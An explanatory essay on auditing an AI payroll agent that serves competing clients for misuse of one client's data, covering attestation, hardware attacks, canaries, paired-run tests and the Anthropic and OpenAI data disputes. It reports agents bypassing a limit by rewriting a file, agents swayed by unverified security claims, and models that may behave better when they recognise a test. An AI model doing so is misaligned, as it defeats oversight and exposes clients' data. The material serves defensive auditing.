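- **The filter's mistakes.** One filter in their tests, Llama Guard 3, caught only 54% of unsafe messages.
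- **A dishonest developer.** The filter is public, so the developer can practise against it until the agent gets past it.
- **Flaws in the surrounding program.** An agent that can run commands inside the protected area might bypass the filter altogether.
- **Outside services.** The test agent used GPT-5.1 over the internet, so the attestation covered how the program called the model but not what happened on the model company's servers.

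Jin and colleagues warn developers not to advertise proof of which code ran as proof of safety. Proof that a leak filter checked every message to A would not rule out influence, because such filters don't detect it.

An attested wrapper would prove more if it controlled what the agent receives instead of checking the agent's answer. It could start each job for A with an empty context window and fetch only A's files. That program would be short enough to read, and B wouldn't need to trust the model. But as with any separation, the proof wouldn't cover what the weights learned from B or jobs that properly need B's figure.

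Correct code can also process the wrong data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains that a protected program can prove that it fetched data from a particular source, but not that the source was right. If the bureau's systems have filed a note about B's pay in A's folder, the wrapper will fetch it and the attestation will still be valid.

### Attacks on the hardware

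In October 2025, researchers published several attacks that used a device fitted between a server's processor and its memory. The processors encrypt what they write to memory, but the same data at the same location always produced the same encrypted text, which the researchers exploited. Some of the attacks recovered the keys that sign attestations. With such a key, an attacker can sign a statement that approved code is running in a protected area when it isn't, and B's software would then release its data to an ordinary machine. Intel and AMD replied that these products are not designed to resist attacks that require physical access to the machine.

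That reply is reasonable if the servers are in a large cloud company's guarded data centre. It is less reassuring if the bureau keeps them in its own office, because the bureau is the party B wants protection from. B should therefore ask who owns the machines as well as which chips they use. Apple's design for Google's data centres goes further than most. Apple keeps a permanent record of every machine in the system and requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers for the most sensitive components, so one stolen key should not be enough to defeat the check.

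An operator may also learn something without breaking into the protected area. Cheu and colleagues acknowledge that their system doesn't yet hide the length of encrypted data, the timing of programs or the pattern of memory use. The length of B's encrypted payroll, for example, could reveal roughly how many people B employs. Shortcuts in software design can expose more. Forough and colleagues describe a 2026 attack on systems that protect only part of a model and reuse the same secret values to save time. The attack recovered the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model in about six minutes.

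### Telling an agent that it is secure

Attestation might help agents decide what to share if they disclosed secrets only in places they could verify were secure. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested whether they do, using ten models in 2,000 runs. Each model acted for an inventor and answered an investor's questions about an unsold invention. In the secure version, the computer would delete everything if there was no deal, so the inventor's agent had good reason to speak openly. A second model scored how much the agent disclosed, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

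| What the agent was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| The environment is not secure | 0.30 |
| The environment is secure | 0.45 |
| The environment is secure, and the attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| The environment is secure, and the attestation check failed | 0.09 |

An unsupported claim of security raised disclosure by almost half. A successful check added little on average, but its effect varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score rose from 0.24 to 0.64, while GPT-4o's fell by 0.53. All ten models disclosed less after a failed check.

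The attestations were simulated and the negotiation was invented, so the scores are weak evidence of how a payroll agent would treat a real certificate. But the agents knew about their environment only from text in the context window, and they had no independent way to check whether it was secure. If A's manager wrote that the session was running in a secure enclave and that B's figures would be deleted afterwards, some agents might become more willing to share those figures. The software that holds the keys should check the attestation before the agent receives any data, and the agent should not be able to influence the result.

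## Auditing an agent for misuse of client data

B has a legal right to audit the bureau, but the law doesn't specify what an auditor should look for. Acquisition is the easiest breach to find because a good log lists every time the agent opened one of B's records.

### Tying each read to a job

Many logs record only that an account opened a table at a certain time. If the bureau's agent uses one account for all its clients, such an entry can't show whether the agent was running B's payroll or advising A. A useful entry would look more like this:

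```
time:        2026-11-03 14:02:17
job:         7731, advice on a job offer
client:      A
agent:       pay agent, version 12; sub-agent 3
window:      opened 14:01:50, empty at start
tool call:   get_employee(id = E-417, fields = "*")
returned:    record E-417, owner B, 14 fields
permission:  staff login covering A, B and C
```

The auditor compares the client the job is for with the owner of the record. Here the agent read B's record during a job for A, and B has not agreed to that use, so the read is a breach. The bureau's scheduling software has to fill in the job and the client, because an agent might get them wrong. The sub-agent number lets the auditor trace work that a lead agent passed to a sub-agent, and the window line shows whether figures from an earlier job could still have been in the agent's context.

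The log has to record the data the agent received as well as what it requested. In PrivacyPeek, Zhang and colleagues decided which sources, fields, dates and file formats each task required before any agent ran. Software then searched everything the tools returned for items outside that scope. All file access went through logged tools, so an agent couldn't avoid the log by writing its own code to open a file. The bureau's agent needs the same restriction, because in Baig and colleagues' hotel tests, agents that could run commands got around a limit by rewriting a file.

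The bureau's staff could define the scope once for each type of job, since nobody could do it by hand for every job. For example, writing a job offer for client A requires A's pay bands, the candidate's application and public salary data, and the software can flag any other data for a person to check.

A log that stores the returned salaries would become another pool of clients' data. Hashing the salaries doesn't prevent this, because someone could hash every whole number up to 200,000 in under a second and see which ones match. The bureau can instead log only each record's number and version. Or it can log a keyed hash of the salary, which nobody can compute without a secret key, and keep the key from people who read the log.

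A clean log is weak evidence that A's job didn't use B's data, because the data may have arrived through an old note. Shahriar and colleagues found that agents wrote the user's secret in their notes in 93% of sessions when the first task required it, and in 26% when it didn't. Once the secret was in the notes, the agent's later choice revealed it more than 80% of the time in both groups. An auditor should therefore look for B's figures in the notes that A's jobs start with, which can catch a problem before the agent gives any advice.

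### Planting a false record

A canary record is a distinctive false record that a client plants in its own data to detect later use of that data. B could add a fictitious former senior engineer with an unusual name and a final salary of 73,418. If that name appears in a note in A's folder or in a report to A, B's data has entered the work for A, and an innocent explanation is very unlikely.

The invented engineer has to be listed as a former employee, or the agent may try to pay them and report them to the tax authority. The record should also look useful for estimating engineers' pay, since an agent has no reason to copy one that doesn't. The bureau's staff shouldn't know which record is false.

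A canary can also show whether a model trained on B's files. In 2019 Carlini and colleagues proposed a measure called exposure. B picks the false salary at random from, say, 1,024 possible values and gives the full list to an auditor. After training, the auditor measures how probable the model finds the record with each value, ranks the values and calculates:

```
exposure = log₂(number of values) − log₂(rank of the planted value)
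```

If the planted value ranks first, the exposure is 10. A model not trained on the record would rank that value first by chance only once in 1,024 times, which gives B a false-alarm rate it can defend. But the auditor needs access to the model's probabilities, which companies that rent out closed models often don't provide.

Detection rates vary widely with the design of the canaries. Panda and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in a fine-tuned model with half a billion weights, a tester could detect 49.6% of their best canaries at a 1% false-alarm rate, compared with 4.2% for an earlier design. The best canaries were built from tokens that appeared nowhere else in the training data. With canaries that good, B could plant 20 and raise the alarm if the test flags at least three. If the results were independent, false alarms would occur about once in 1,000 audits, and the test would almost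 never miss training on B's file. But the canaries go through the same training run, so the results won't be fully independent.

Meeus and colleagues had much less success in 2024, when they planted false passages in the training data of a 1.3-billion-parameter model built from scratch. Even with long passages repeated 1,000 times, a tester who compared a planted passage with an unplanted one would identify the planted one only about 75% of the time. The team couldn't detect medium-length passages repeated 100 times, and a monthly payroll repeats each employee's record only 12 times a year. The bureau's case is probably closer to Panda and colleagues' experiment, because a contractor is more likely to fine-tune a model on a small set of client files than to build one.

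### Testing for records nobody planted

If B planted nothing, the auditor can try a membership test, which checks whether a model assigns B's real records a higher probability than it would if it hadn't been trained on them. Duan and colleagues tried several of these tests in 2024 on models with up to 12 billion weights, and most did barely better than guessing. The models had been trained on most of their text only about once, and text inside and outside the training set was often very similar. A model is easier to test if a contractor has fine-tuned it on a small file for several passes.

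False alarms are a more basic problem. In a 2024 paper, Jie Zhang, Debeshee Das, Gautam Kamath and Florian Tramèr argued that a membership test of this kind can't prove that a model trained on someone's data. To know the false-alarm rate, the tester would need an otherwise identical model that wasn't trained on the data, and nobody has one. The test might flag B's payslips only because the model had trained on C's, which use the same template. Random canaries avoid this problem because the tester can compare the value B chose at random with the values B could have chosen but didn't.

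Neither method is very good at detecting whether one client's data influenced work for another. An agent setting pay for a real employee has no reason to use the record of a fictional former employee, and an output such as "offer 62,000" contains no record to recognise. A model may also have trained on client B's payroll with B's permission and never used it for client A, so evidence that it trained on the data does not prove misuse.

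### The paired-run test

To find influence, the auditor has to change B's record and see whether A's offer changes. The procedure for the engineer's salary would be:

1. Save the starting point of A's job, including A's request and pay bands, the public salary data, the agent's notes and the exact version of the model.
2. Make two copies. B's record shows 61,000 in one and 75,000 in the other. Change everything that depends on the salary as well, so that a 5% pension contribution rises from 3,050 to 3,750.
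3. Run each copy 100 times, in random order. Restore the notes and clear the caches after every run. Otherwise a note written at 61,000 could reach a run at 75,000, or a semantic cache could return an earlier answer and make the two copies look alike.
4. Compare the offers.

Suppose the results are as follows. The numbers are invented.

| B's record | Runs | Average offer to the engineer | Standard deviation |
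|---|---|---|---|
| 61,000 | 100 | 61,900 | 3,000 |
| 75,000 | 100 | 63,400 | 3,200 |

The difference between the averages is 1,500. Its standard error, which measures how much that difference would vary if the auditor repeated the whole experiment, is

```
SE = √( s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂ )
   = √( 3,000²/100 + 3,200²/100 )  ≈  439
```

where s is the standard deviation and n the number of runs. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the difference, from about 640 to 2,360. If B's record had no effect, a difference this large would occur less than once in 1,000 experiments. Since nothing else differed between the copies, the auditor can conclude that B's record influenced the offer, even though the agent passed on only about 11% of the change.

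Averages can hide an effect. When B pays more, for example, the agent might give a different start date, or raise some offers and lower others. The auditor can train a second model to predict which copy an answer came from, then test it on answers not used in training. If it is right for 120 of 200 answers, where chance would give about 100, the answers carry some trace of B's record. He and colleagues used a similar observer to test their shopping agent.

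The test as described covers records that the agent can reach or has already read. To test what the model learned in training from B's files, the bureau would have to train it with and without them, preferably several times each because training is random too. The bureau might be able to afford this for small adapters but not for a large model.

### How many runs a small effect needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d, at the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs roughly

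```
n = 15.7 × (s / d)²
```

runs of each copy. With a standard deviation of 3,000:

| True effect on the offer | Runs of each copy |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 6 |
| 1,500 | 63 |
| 500 | 565 |
| 50 | 56,500 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of runs needed to detect it. The formula is unreliable for very small samples, so an auditor shouldn't stop at six runs. At five cents a run, detecting an effect of 500 would cost about $57, and detecting an effect of 50 about $5,650. That is a modest price for auditing one important type of job, but not for auditing every type the bureau does.

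The auditor has to choose a tolerance before starting, say 500, and pass the agent only if the confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −500 and 500. Finding no significant difference isn't enough, because a test with only ten runs would miss almost any difference. With a 90% interval, which is standard for this purpose, an agent that ignores B's record would have about an 80% chance of passing after 620 runs of each copy.

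The statistics don't establish that 500 is the right tolerance. B and the bureau could set a tolerance in their contract, but A also has an interest in what it is, and the engineer perhaps has the largest interest.

### Random variation, and agents that notice the test

One pair of runs proves very little, because agents often do the same task differently each time. In *Thinking Is Not Telling*, Li, Oh and colleagues (2026) ran agents three times on each simulated customer-service task. The agents' success rates imply that, in two runs of the same retail task, one would succeed and the other fail about 20–24% of the time, depending on the model. Setting a model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most probable next token, doesn't remove the variation entirely. Shahriar and colleagues used this setting and still warn that models they reached over the internet may give different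 outputs.

Thousands of runs of a single task also show only how the agent handles that task. A better test would use 40 different job offers with 15 runs of each copy, calculate the difference for each job, and base the uncertainty on how much those differences vary.

An agent may behave better if it recognises a test. Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at distinguishing transcripts of tests from those of real use, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People scored 0.92. Newer models may well do better. The best defence is to replay real past jobs from saved copies, with only B's record changed. The auditor can also compare the agent's behaviour in the test with its logs. If it opens other clients' files in 5% of ordinary jobs but never during the test, the test has missed that behaviour.

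The altered record has to be believable too. If the auditor changes a salary from 61,000 to 75,000 but the grade beside it stops at 64,000, the new figure looks like a mistake, and an agent that would have relied on the true salary may ignore it. Even a believable 75,000 could mislead the auditor if A's pay band ends at 66,000, because the agent might decide that A can't win this engineer and recommend its usual opening offer. The average would then barely move. The auditor should try several values, including some close to the true one.

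### When public data says the same thing

Suppose a public salary survey also gives 61,000 for engineers like this one. An agent that had never seen B's record might well offer 62,000. If the agent makes that offer in 70% of runs when it can see B's record and 40% when it can't, the offer multiplies the odds that it saw the record by only 0.7/0.4, or 1.75. Someone who started out 50% confident that the agent had seen the record would move to 64%. That is a reason to investigate, but it would only weakly support a complaint by B.

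The paired-run test handles this better than B can from outside, because the survey is the same in both copies. But the survey can still distort the result. When B's record is 75,000, it conflicts with the survey, and the agent may trust the survey instead. When the record is 61,000, it is consistent with the survey, and the agent may make a firmer offer than it would from the survey alone. The auditor should repeat the test without the survey, and with B's record removed.

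### Published tests on agents

The closest published test to the one described here is AgentTell, by Shahriar and colleagues. Their leakage score for each secret is the percentage of sessions in which an agent that knew the secret chose the matching option, minus the percentage in which an agent that knew no secret chose it. Average scores ranged from 53 percentage points for the Qwen model to 66 for GPT-5.6 Luna. In 14 of the 20 scenarios, all six models showed an effect distinguishable from chance.

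They ran each combination of task and secret only three times, but pooled the runs across five tasks and every possible secret in a scenario. An auditor could save money in the same way. They also made sure that web page addresses didn't reveal the secret, and a payroll test would need the same care with file names.

Li and colleagues used a different design to study what agents tell customers. At the last exchange before an agent first changed an order or booking, they inserted information the agent had left out and checked whether its next action improved. They also tried inserting other material, to make sure that any improvement wasn't just due to extra text. The bureau could likewise insert B's record just before the agent chooses an offer, which would avoid rerunning the whole job. This would measure what the agent does with a figure it already has, but not how often it looks for one.

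No published experiment seems to have run the full test on an agent that serves competing clients. Dong and colleagues used a similar method, changing only a customer's income, but their test used a single customer's own data.

### The dispute over Anthropic's enzyme discovery

A dispute from September 2026 shows how hard it is to prove to an outsider that a system did not use their data. Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its agents had made the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes how the agents searched 1.9 billion groups of related proteins and noticed a family of enzymes whose genes sit beside unusual repeated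 stretches of DNA.

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, had studied these enzymes with colleagues for about four years without publishing their findings. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (Irish Times, 2026), reprinted from the New York Times, reports that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre worried that Anthropic had used it to train later models, and wanted to know whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or with help from the team's work.

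According to the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2026), Mestre saw clear overlaps between the two findings, especially in the repeated DNA beside the enzymes. But Mestre could not tell whether the team's work had influenced Anthropic's result, and had no evidence that the company had used it directly.

Anthropic told The New York Times that it knew of no earlier published description of the enzyme system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its molecular biology team had no access to records of that input, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog, yapay zekayı eğittiğinden*. Science and Technology Daily reports that Anthropic also said Claude's distinctive contribution was recognising that the enzymes belonged to a larger system.

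Both accounts could be true. The enzymes exist in nature, so two groups can find them independently, much as B's payroll and a public survey can both show 61,000. The newspaper quotes an AI safety researcher who argues that models can increasingly reach such results from published knowledge alone. But Mestre had good reason to ask, because the team had given a company its unpublished work, the company had announced a very similar result, and nobody outside the company could inspect what had happened in between.

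In the session transcripts that Yoon and colleagues present, Claude examines the DNA sequences directly and recognises the odd repeats. They also link this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. These findings are some evidence for Anthropic's account of the search. But a model that had learned from the Copenhagen drafts to look for such repeats might have produced similar transcripts, so they can't rule out an effect of training. A model's stated reasoning also doesn't reliably reveal what influenced it.

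### Denying access is different from denying influence

A similar dispute arose that month over the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had put their drafts into OpenAI's coding tool Codex for most of a year before OpenAI announced its own solution. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes Buckmaster, who says he asked whether the model had trained on those sessions or could access them. OpenAI replied that the model had not looked up user data. Buckmaster says he asked again about training and got no answer.

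That reply addressed acquisition, but the question was largely about influence. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first could not rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models. According to *Could your chatbot reveal a research direction to a scientific rival?* (Research POP, 2026), the company later announced that its investigation had confirmed that the pair's recent Codex activity could not have influenced the model or the result. Like Mestre, Buckmaster does not claim to have proof.

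Research POP, summarising an article in *Science*, describes another way to use conversations that a denial of training might not cover. A company could analyse many conversations together and learn which problems researchers are working on, where they are stuck and which projects seem close to success. In a small field, a few people who keep asking about the same unusual enzyme would stand out. There is no evidence that this happened in either dispute. Similarly, if B's managers had asked the agent several questions about raising their engineers' pay, a payroll bureau could learn that B was about to do so without anyone reading a payslip.

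### Evidence that could settle such a case

One distinctive item might be enough to prove that a model was trained on a client's data. The Copenhagen team could give an auditor details that appear in its drafts but nowhere in print, such as a private name for a gene or a mistake it later corrected. If the model reliably completes a sentence with that mistake, it almost certainly learned it from the drafts. If it doesn't, that is only weak evidence that the drafts weren't used, because models don't retain most of what they are trained on.

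To prove that it didn't use the drafts, the company would need several kinds of evidence together:

| Evidence | What it could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A full list of the data in every training run | Whether the drafts, or close copies, went into the model | Lessons drawn from many conversations |
| Access logs for users' sessions | Whether the biology team or its agents opened the drafts | Anything people learned in conversation |
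| Every instruction to the agents, with dates | How closely people directed the search | Why they chose that direction |
| Repeat searches by a model that finished training before the team shared its drafts | Whether a model can find the system without them | Little if it succeeds; if it fails, it may simply be weaker |

The last row is a version of the paired-run test. If an older model given the same instructions finds the enzymes about as often, the drafts weren't necessary. That would be the most persuasive evidence in Anthropic's favor, but the drafts could still have helped the newer model. The dated instructions would show whether Anthropic's scientists gave the agents only high-level direction.

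These records are stronger evidence if the company can't rewrite them after a complaint. It could give an independent body a hash of its training-data list when training begins. In a dispute, an auditor could then check that the list hasn't changed. This wouldn't prove that the original list was complete, though attestation could link the list to the program that did the training. Research POP suggests that users keep dated copies of what they shared, stored outside the company's platform.

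Neither party should hold all the evidence. An auditor that both accept could read the drafts and the company's records under a duty of confidence and publish only the findings. In the bureau's case, A and B would have to agree on the auditor, and it would help if the bureau didn't choose or pay the auditor on its own.

### Testing without reading other clients' files

The paired-run test doesn't require A or B to reveal any real secrets. The auditor can invent an engineer, put the invented salary in a test copy of B's payroll, and write a job offer that resembles A's usual requests. If the auditor wants to replay A's real jobs, the bureau can run them itself, or in a protected environment, and release only the number of runs, the average difference and its uncertainty. The auditor should supply the altered values and choose the jobs, since the bureau might pick easy ones.

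Logs require more care. B is entitled to know how often the agent read its records during other clients' jobs, but from an entry such as "A, job offer, 3 November", B would learn that A is hiring. The auditor can examine the full entries and give B a monthly count, with enough detail about any breach for B to act on it. When there are only two competitors, even a count can reveal something, so B may need to accept only a finding on whether the agent broke the rule.

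An auditor can look for B's documents in the bureau's training data by comparing keyed hashes of long passages from both, so neither side has to show its text to the other. This method finds exact copies but misses paraphrases. A paraphrase such as "engineers at this grade move for about 62,000" would go undetected unless someone had recorded where it came from.

All these tests depend on records that the bureau might otherwise delete. To replay a job, the bureau needs the old model, the notes and the files as they were that day, but B's contract may require it to erase B's data soon after use. One compromise is to keep encrypted snapshots for a fixed period, perhaps a year, and let B hold the key to its own part. The bureau would then need B's cooperation to run a replay, and B could end the arrangement by destroying the key.
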